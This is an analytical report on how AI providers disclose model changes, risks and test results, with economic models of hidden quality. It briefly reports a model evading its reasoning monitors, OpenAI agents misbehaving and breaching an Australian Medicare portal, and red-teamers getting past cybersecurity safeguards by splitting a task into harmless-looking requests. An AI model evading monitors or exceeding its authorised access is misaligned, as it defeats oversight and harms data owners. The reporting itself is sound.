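A dishonest seller can defeat the test by using the cheaper model for only some of the replies. If that share is ρ, the squared discrepancy is multiplied by ρ². At 20%, the 0.30 in the example becomes 0.012, which is easy to mistake for chance. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that with 20% of replies substituted, the test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest seller.

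A seller might also recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to counter this by testing each prompt separately and combining the results so that strong evidence from a few prompts still counts. This helps only if the seller fails to recognise some of the auditor's prompts.

Honest sellers can also fail the test because they choose their own randomness settings, add their own system prompts and often document neither. *API-TAIL* therefore treats a range of settings as legitimate and uses a local copy of the model to calculate how likely the model was to produce each word the seller returned.

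These checks all require a trusted copy of the model, which an auditor can get for a model with public weights but not for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. For those models, outsiders can check a reseller by comparing its replies with the provider's own, or check the provider by comparing its current replies with last month's. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make this monitoring cheap enough for a user with no special access. The method can detect a change but may not distinguish an edited system prompt from a compressed model. It also cannot show that the original model was the one the provider claimed.

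### What providers promise about changes

OpenAI publishes dated release notes, but some entries are late or nearly empty. The entry for a November 2024 update to GPT-4o mini lists who received it but doesn't describe what changed. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, 2026, but the notes only mention this in the February 4 entry. They first mention the safety routing in the October 3 entry, about a week after users had noticed it.

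OpenAI also varies how much notice it gives before retiring a model from ChatGPT. In January 2026, it gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models. The #keep4o campaign considers this a breach of a promise to give "plenty" of notice. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reports more complaints in November, this time from users who consider the replacement inferior. Old conversations can continue on a new model, and OpenAI moved them automatically when it retired GPT-5.1.

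After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on the systems that customers use. The following March, a new bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At first, Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce what users were reporting, and finding the cause took more than a week. The company has since promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and slower rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

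Anthropic also says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but this promise does not rule out changes to product settings that worsen results. In March 2026 it deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, although its own tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting. The model was the same, and a message in the product explained the change and let users reverse it. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic restored the old one a month later after complaints.

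Business customers can get some protection from version pinning, which means asking the API for a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can change safety policies and server software without changing the version. Pinning would not have protected customers from Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which were in the systems that ran the models. The paper therefore recommends that companies run their own tests for unwanted changes.

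## What providers publish about risk, and what they leave out

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model on September 3, 2026. The card reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, replies more safely in hard conversations about self-harm, and scores 64.7 instead of 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. It also reports that Astra has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that Astra sometimes evaded those monitors when testers pushed it to.

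OpenAI publishes more specific figures for people who let Astra act for them. It tested the model on tasks in email, web browsing and other office software, with ambiguous instructions that invited mistakes, and Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.4% of the time. The version users get has a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, which lowered the rate only slightly, to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks stayed about the same. The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more, cutting its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.

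### What a user cannot learn from a system card

The card is much less useful for estimating how often the chatbot harms people. OpenAI built its main chat safety tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". To test for factual errors, it used conversations in which users had already reported a mistake. Such tests are good for comparing two models, but a 90% score does not mean that one user in ten gets a harmful reply.

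A card published on launch day cannot report how the model has behaved with the public. OpenAI could add this later. In September it logged six changes to the Astra card, including corrected HealthBench scores and material on newer products, but it listed no new figures on harm in public use. OpenAI has published measurements of live use before, in the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, which included early ones for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A month before that card, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not measure how ChatGPT's replies affected them.

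Users also can't easily tell whether each safeguard works. OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model without the filters and other protections that surround it in ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to test a model, but nobody uses the model in that form. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the September 2026 model, goes further and reports results with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Adding the prompt raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%, and the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused from zero to 0.34%. Users can therefore see both the benefit and the drawback of that one safeguard. Anthropic still left out its automatic monitoring of live conversations, so even the higher figure does not describe the complete product.

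A reader who sees only a model's test score cannot tell how serious its failures were. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, lower than Fable 5's 96.94%, and most of its shortfall against Anthropic's previous release came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's strict grading counted such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use, though many drug charities give similar advice.

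### How common the gaps are

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about risk than most of their competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections and new disclosures, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

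The companies scored an average of 32% on the five indicators about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 60%, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and Midjourney scored zero. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Twelve published tests of what the model could do. Only IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk tests.

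Companies disclosed even less about whether their safeguards work. Eight described the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well these worked. None released enough material for anyone else to reproduce that evidence.

The index measures disclosure, so a company earns the point for publishing test results even if they are terrible. Its best-known finding is that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a loss of transparency. But they kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter, which may explain some of the fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish, which is better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

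A narrower review followed in May 2026. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. The study tracks how 13 providers document what happens after release, including how people use the models, how that use affects society, and what incidents occur. It does not measure the same things as the index, so it cannot show whether index scores have recovered.

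Small developers often publish nothing about risk. Many share their models on the website Hugging Face with a description called a model card, which is usually much shorter than a system card. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. A keyword search found a section on risk in 14% of them. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of others, and most were the site's default template with nothing filled in. Only 2,672 cards, about 0.6% of the total, had risk text of their own.

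Many of the models on Hugging Face are experiments that hardly anyone uses, so these figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. They are more relevant to users of small apps built on free models. The developers who did write about risk tended to focus on bias and technical limits. When Rao and colleagues compared the model cards with a database of real incidents, the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation. The database draws on news reports, which over-represent dramatic cases, but developers do seem to pay too little attention to what people will do with their models.

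The largest companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept. Because the frameworks are about catastrophes, even a perfect one would tell users little about risks such as bad medical advice.

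### Why a high score can mislead

Companies publish capability scores far more readily than risk results, but those scores can also mislead people who rely on a chatbot every day. A headline score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could get easy questions right every time.

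The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times. If a model answered a question correctly c times, the chance that four of its six answers, picked at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers picked are correct.

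Suppose a model is right every time on three of the four questions in a group and five times out of six on the fourth. Its single-try score is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries on the fourth question avoid the mistake, so its consistency score for the group is 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Users often check an answer by asking again, which would not have exposed these mistakes.

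Single-try scores can also make models look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Neither score measures how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong, and more than half of those questions include a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who only types text would probably see fewer mistakes. People correctly answered about 91% of the questions they tried.

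### Warnings in the chat window

Most users will never open a system card or a benchmark paper. They are more likely to see the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The notice is the same for a pasta recipe and a question about mixing medicines, so it does not help users decide which answers to check.

When Anthropic's models failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so users cannot assume that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

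Warnings in AI models' medical answers have nearly disappeared. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several years on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and checked the replies for disclaimers, such as a statement that the AI is not a substitute for a doctor. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

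Disclaimers in medical answers reached users while they were reading the advice, unlike system cards, though users may not have acted on the warnings. An answer without a disclaimer can still be correct, and newer models give better medical answers than those of 2022. Many users also find constant warnings annoying, and OpenAI considers it progress that Astra is less likely to add excessive caveats.

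Lawmakers have focused on making sure users know they are talking to a machine. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to make this clear unless it is obvious. California's SB 243 has had a similar rule for companion chatbots since January 2026, and requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. These rules help when a customer-service bot has a human name or a lonely person starts to forget they are talking to a machine, but they don't help a ChatGPT user judge whether an answer is reliable.

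### Incidents that companies disclosed late

Incident reports can alert people to failures that testing missed, but only if they come in time. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) had misbehaved. Fortune reported that most of the cases dated from May or June.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

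Security researchers often have good reason to delay announcing a weakness publicly, because attackers could exploit it before anyone fixes it. But that doesn't justify withholding it from the system's owner, who has to fix it and check what was taken. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it withheld information the government needed, but if it found out much later, the bigger problem was its monitoring.

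Incidents have also changed how companies assess their own models. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a misbehaving model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures about its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Information about such incidents is just as useful to customers and governments deciding how far to trust these models.

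Ordinary chat users can also learn about a model's weakness after the provider has replaced the model. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published results from a new test of difficult mental health conversations. ChatGPT's default model from August gave acceptable replies 27% of the time, compared with 93% for the version that had replaced it more than three weeks earlier, on October 3. Because the test was new, OpenAI may not have had the August model's score while that model was the default.

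### What outside assessors add

When a company reports on itself, it chooses what to test and how to describe the results. Some outside testing leaves much of that control with the company. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm's staff spent about 74 hours sending more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked harmless. Four of these led to a working attack, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

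This is much more informative than a bare statement that the safeguards passed. But readers get the findings from Anthropic, which also decided how to classify them.

The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have more independence. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's team of six publishes, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. These assessors also publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay as well as redactions.

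The right to publish matters because it lets an assessor contradict the company in public. Redactions such as those in METR's October report reduce this benefit, because readers get the assessor's conclusion but not the evidence for it. That is still better than having only the company's conclusion, provided the assessor states what kind of material is missing.

Delays can also do harm, because models are soon replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that. A report published two months late may describe a model that most users have already stopped using.

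### What the law requires companies to publish

New laws in the EU, California and New York require the largest developers to document risks, but much of that documentation goes to officials rather than users.

| Law | What the public gets | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data, and in some cases summaries of safety reports | Technical documents on request, full safety reports, serious incidents |
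| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents |

Wan and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The public summary of training data is useful to writers who want to know whether a company used their books, but it doesn't cover how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Developers must also explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, so those companies may get information that their own users do not.

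The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed it in full, and xAI had signed part of it. Signatories with the most powerful models send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They also report serious incidents, within ten days if a model may have been involved in a death. They must publish summaries of their safety reports only if this is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

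California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and justify it as far as they can.

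California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state keeps these reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

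A chatbot that tells one person to take a dangerous dose of a drug would not normally come near SB 53's thresholds. Giving a thousand people the same advice in separate conversations would not normally do so either, because the law's definition covers single incidents. SB 53 was a response to fears of disaster, so the reports published under it are least informative about the harms ordinary users are most likely to meet. Consumer and product liability law may still require a warning in such cases.

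### Reasons for withholding information

Some secrecy, such as keeping successful attacks on a model private, protects the public. But a provider can often publish a result without the method, as Anthropic did with Trajectory Labs' attacks. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied even describe how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

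Secrecy can also keep a test useful. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private, because developers might otherwise train their models on the answers. This conflicts with the index's requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce every test. One solution is to let independent assessors test models on the private questions and publish the scores.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold details of a model's design and training than to withhold its risks. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as details Anthropic did not disclose. Competitors could learn a lot from these, but most users would have little use for them. A model's failure rate on questions about medication would help users a great deal and reveal almost nothing about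 how to build the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could make lawsuits more likely, which may give companies another reason to withhold such figures, though not one that benefits users.

OpenAI draws many of its hardest tests from real conversations, some of them about suicide or eating disorders. Privacy is a good reason to withhold those transcripts, but not to withhold totals, which reveal far less about any one user.

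Companies also worry that publishing test results will cause false alarm. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for a mental health test on which ChatGPT's August 2025 model scored 27%. Readers might wrongly conclude that the model failed nearly three-quarters of people in crisis, and some might stop using a tool that was helping them. To avoid this misunderstanding without withholding the score, OpenAI could print it next to a forecast from its deployment simulations.

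## Why competition does not force full disclosure, and what users do with it

If customers care about safety, the provider with the safest chatbot should gain by proving it, and its rivals should have to publish their own results or lose business. Economists have worked on this idea since 1970, mostly using used cars, insurance and boxes of fruit as examples. Their models show when competition makes sellers disclose what they know, and why it makes chatbot providers disclose only some of it.

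### How hidden quality can drive out the safer product

The best-known model is in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to its field.

Suppose two kinds of product look alike. A safe one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 80, while a risky one is worth 40 and costs 30. Half the products are safe, and only the sellers know which. Buyers will then pay at most the average value, (100 + 40) / 2 = 70. Sellers of the safe product would lose 10 on every sale, so they stop selling. Once buyers realise that only risky products remain, the most they will pay falls to 40. Buyers and sellers of safe products therefore lose the gain of 20 they could have shared on each sale.

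The result depends on whether more or less than two-thirds of products are safe. If 70% are safe, buyers will pay up to 82 and both kinds stay on the market. If 60% are safe, buyers will pay only 76 and the safe product disappears.

Akerlof's own example is more extreme. The quality of used cars varies evenly from worthless to excellent, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. At any price p, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than p to them. The average car on sale is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for something worth 3p/4, so no cars sell at any price.

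Chatbots do not fit this model exactly. A car owner can only sell the car or keep it, but a provider decides how much to spend on making its product safe. Hidden quality is therefore more likely to make providers skip tests and use weaker safeguards than to drive careful companies out of the market. Careful companies can also stay in business by competing on qualities that customers can see, such as how well a chatbot writes code.

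One of Akerlof's more general points does apply here. When buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, all the sellers share the reward for good quality. A company that makes its therapy chatbot safer may slightly raise people's trust in therapy chatbots, but its careless competitors benefit from that trust too.

### Why silence should count against a seller

Two articles argued, to the contrary, that sellers who cannot lie will reveal what they know, because buyers assume the worst about anything withheld. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label blank or vague but may not lie. A sensible buyer who sees a blank label will assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same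 reasoning, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose five providers' chatbots give bad answers to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of questions about medication. If none of them publishes its rate, customers assume the average, 3%. The two best providers have lower rates than that, so they publish. The average among the silent ones is now 4%, which gives the provider at 3% a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the provider at 4% publishes as well. Customers can now work out that the last provider's rate is 5% even if it doesn't publish. Economists call this unravelling.

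The lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) describe this result as roughly the inverse of the lemons model, in which bad products pull down the price of good ones because sellers cannot prove quality. When sellers can prove it, good products pull down the price of bad ones. In the example with two products, the seller of the safe one would pay up to 20 per sale to prove it is safe. If proof costs more than that, the market goes back to selling only the risky product.

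Under Grossman's assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when a single company sells a product that nobody has tried before.

Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published the results of risk tests when they released a model, and some that scored zero on risk have many customers. If the argument that competition forces full disclosure held for chatbots, only the worst provider would keep quiet about risk, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for this market.

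### Testing the assumptions against chatbots

The argument applies only to facts that an outsider can check. Grossman contrasts a box of apples, which anyone can count after buying it, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can check. Providers' claims fall somewhere in between. An auditor with access to the model can rerun a fixed set of questions and confirm the score. A failure rate in real conversations is much harder to confirm, because the auditor would need the logs, and experts do not always agree on what counts as a failure.

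Milgrom points out that full disclosure also requires the buyer to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Users cannot check this for OpenAI or Anthropic. An assessor inside the company can come closer to checking it, but only for the subjects that the agreement covers.

Disclosure also has to be cheap for competition to force it. In one of Autor's examples, an appraisal costs $5,000 and buyers value every painting at 50% more than its owner does. Appraising a painting that the owner values at less than $10,000 is not worthwhile, because the gain from selling it would not cover the fee. Small companies face a similar problem with safety testing. A $200,000 test costs $200 per user for an app with 1,000 users, but a fifth of a cent per user for a service with 100 million. The largest providers can afford to test, and publishing the results costs almost nothing,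 but the reaction, including bad headlines and lawsuits, may cost them a great deal.

Full disclosure also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. Suppose that 100 companies offer chatbots for people in distress, that half of the chatbots handle a crisis well, and that half of the companies in each group have tested theirs. The 25 that got a good result publish it. The other 75 say nothing. Of these, 25 failed the test, 25 would pass if they took it, and 25 would fail. A customer who reasons perfectly will conclude that a silent company has a one in three chance of having a good chatbot, but can't tell a company that knows its chatbot is bad from one that never tested. Milgrom noted that his model could cover cases where it is uncertain what the seller knows, but left them for later work.

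The assumption that fits ordinary users worst is that they notice when a company discloses nothing and draw conclusions from it. Someone choosing a chatbot app would have to know that a test for suicide conversations exists, and then notice that the app's maker has not published a score. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews some evidence from food labels on how shoppers behave. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them and makers of unhealthy food often did not. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, the new labels would have had much less effect.

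Even attentive customers can absorb only a limited number of facts, and Milgrom showed that sellers then report the most favourable ones. If a provider has forty test results and customers will look at only five, it shows its best five. Sceptical customers can infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, but not how bad they are.

The argument works better for business customers. A bank can demand test results before it signs a contract and treat a refusal as a warning. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publish some unflattering results, although new laws and a desire for governments' trust are probably reasons too. Competition can also discourage disclosure. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work that makes this point. For example, if a provider proves that its product is nearly as good as a rival's, the two may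 have to compete harder on price, so staying vague can be more profitable.

### Advice that users cannot check afterwards

Akerlof's car owners eventually find out whether they bought a lemon, but buyers of a credence good, such as medical advice, may never learn how good it was. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jan Biermann and two co-authors in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them. Explanations could make judging them harder.

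A mechanic can sell each customer too much or too little repair work. A chatbot provider may not tailor its service to each customer, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but it does decide how much computing power to spend on an answer. Subscribers pay the same however long a model works on their question, so the provider saves money by cutting that time short. Business customers who pay by the token pay more for longer answers, which gives the provider an incentive to lengthen them. Neither kind of customer can easily tell how much work a question needed. These incentives are not evidence that any provider has acted on them.

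Zhang and colleagues modeled two competing AI providers to study how hidden quality affects the market. Each provider can offer a more reliable system, which is slower and costs more to run. Each can also pay for a truthful certificate of quality, but only some users will understand it.

Suppose that greater reliability is worth 20 to each user, the delay costs the user 5, and the extra running cost is 3. The reliable system is then worth 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 more per user than the ordinary one. But only people who understand the certificate take the 20 into account when they choose. If they make up a share λ of users, the average user sees an advantage of 20λ − 5. In this model, a provider whose rival offers the ordinary system gains by switching only if the advantage that users see is greater than the extra running cost:

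20λ − 5 > 3, so λ > 0.4

If 30% of users understand the certificate, both companies offer the less reliable system, even though the better one is worth more than it costs and neither company has lied. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If the provider must also pay for development and the certificate, an even larger share of users must understand the certificate to avoid the trap. The study did not measure how many users understand certificates, so its model shows how a trap could arise but not whether chatbots are in one.

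The model is still useful for comparing remedies. Clearer certificates increase the number of users who can reward quality. A minimum standard removes the worse system from the market, which makes sense for medical advice but is too restrictive for someone who just wants quick film suggestions. Liability makes unreliable systems more expensive to sell, and it works even if users don't understand the certificates at all.

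### The incentive not to test

The argument so far applies to sellers who already know the quality of their products. But AI providers have to pay to find out how their chatbots behave, and they may be better off not knowing.

Suppose a provider thinks there is a 70% chance that its chatbot would do well on a new test of conversations about suicide. A good result would bring in $10 million of extra business. A bad result would cost $30 million in repairs, lost customers and lawsuits that use the result as evidence. The expected value of running the test is 0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $30 million = −$2 million. The provider therefore does better by not testing, even though that is worse for the people a repaired chatbot would have protected.

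A disclosure law can make this problem worse if it requires companies to publish every test they run but does not say which tests they must run. Bad results then do more harm to the company, which gives it another reason not to test. A law that requires the tests themselves avoids this. Customers could create similar pressure by treating "we have not tested this" as no better than "we tested it and it failed", but most users do not notice when a company says nothing about a risk.

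Providers also have good reasons to test. A provider that finds a fault before launch can usually fix it more cheaply and avoid a public scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic run many tests that could embarrass them and publish some of the embarrassing results. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025, although staff had discussed the risk. There is no sign that it left the test out to avoid knowing the answer, and neglect explains the gap just as well. Outsiders would find it very hard to prove that a company chose ignorance, which is one reason to decide in advance which tests every provider should run.

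### What reputation, certificates and warranties can repair

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as market remedies for hidden quality. All have some use for chatbots, but most depend on somebody noticing when a product fails.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as ways to make sellers keep their promises without an outside enforcer. A company that cheats gains a little now but loses future sales when customers find out. How well reputation deters cheating therefore depends on how often customers discover it.

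Suppose a provider earns $10 a month from each subscriber and could save $3 of cost per subscriber each month by weakening a safeguard, but subscribers leave once they notice. If the provider values money 1% less for each month it has to wait, a subscriber who stays indefinitely is worth $1,000 today with the safeguard intact. If the provider weakens the safeguard and one subscriber in ten notices each month, that value falls to about $119, so the provider does better to keep it. If only one in 1,000 notices each month, the value rises to about $1,183, and weakening the safeguard is more profitable. In this example, reputation protects users only if more than about 0.3% of them would notice each month.

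Reputation therefore pushes providers most strongly to fix failures that many people see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and Anthropic quickly dropped its invisible safeguard after researchers objected. Rare failures create much less pressure, particularly when the people affected do not realise they got bad advice. Brand names also do little to protect someone who uses a model inside another company's app and may not know whose model it is.

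A certificate lets customers rely on an expert's checks. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for products that a credible third party had verified. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurant kitchens and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in American health care influenced patients' choices, but they also encouraged doctors and hospitals to select patients by risk. A chatbot provider could similarly improve its score by making its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone who mentions suicide.

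Certifying that a failure is rare also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a certifier needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Using software to simulate users makes this affordable but less realistic. The certificate would have to name both the product and the model, and would need renewing whenever the provider made a significant change. A provider that chooses and pays its certifier may look for a lenient one.

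A warranty can signal quality even when nobody can describe or check it directly. Grossman's example is a lawyer who, instead of explaining a long record of past cases, charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Suppose a chatbot provider promises to pay $5,000 for every harmful answer of a certain kind. The promise costs an average of $5 per conversation if such answers occur once in 1,000 conversations, but only 5 cents if they occur once in 100,000. Only the safer provider can afford the promise, so users can infer from the offer that its chatbot is safer.

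A warranty requires an event that both sides can recognise, such as a car breaking down. This works for some uses of AI, such as writing code that must pass an agreed test. Establishing that a chatbot's advice made someone's illness worse is much harder. Grossman's basic model also assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, but chatbot users can, by leaving out an important symptom or deliberately provoking a bad answer to claim the money. A full warranty is therefore unrealistic for most advice.

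### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested what people would do with better information by building a small artificial market and recruiting 330 people online.

Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. They judged whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer on their own or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. They earned 30 coins for every correct answer.

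Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, which was each system's accuracy score on an earlier test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did worse on the task because their training data was poor.

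These six groups had 50 people each. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems with full disclosure, meaning they saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data, so they could always identify the one good system. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and got a fresh set of ten systems. They could therefore learn how common bad systems were, but could not stick with a good one from one decision to the next.

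The settings of the experiment determine the chance of a correct answer for someone who delegates:

| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing one with a high accuracy score | Choosing one known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Without any information, delegating therefore made sense only when three systems were bad. With accuracy scores, it also made sense when six were bad. When nine were bad, it made sense only with full disclosure.

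Without disclosure, participants learned little. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. In the groups with no disclosure or only accuracy scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction but far too little, since with nine bad systems even the best available strategy in the market did worse than guessing.

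Accuracy scores changed which systems people picked, but not how often they delegated. The different choices raised earnings by about 36 coins per task when three systems were bad and about 24 when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that partial disclosure offset a doubling of the bad systems, from three to six, but their earnings figures suggest that it offset most of the damage rather than all of it. Compared with people who faced three bad systems and had no information, those who faced six earned 39 coins less per task without scores and 14 coins less with them, a loss equal to about half a correct answer out of ten.

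Full disclosure helped far more. When nine systems were bad, it raised earnings by about 91 coins per task compared with no disclosure. Yet these participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, this cost them 147 coins over the whole experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by delegating every decision.

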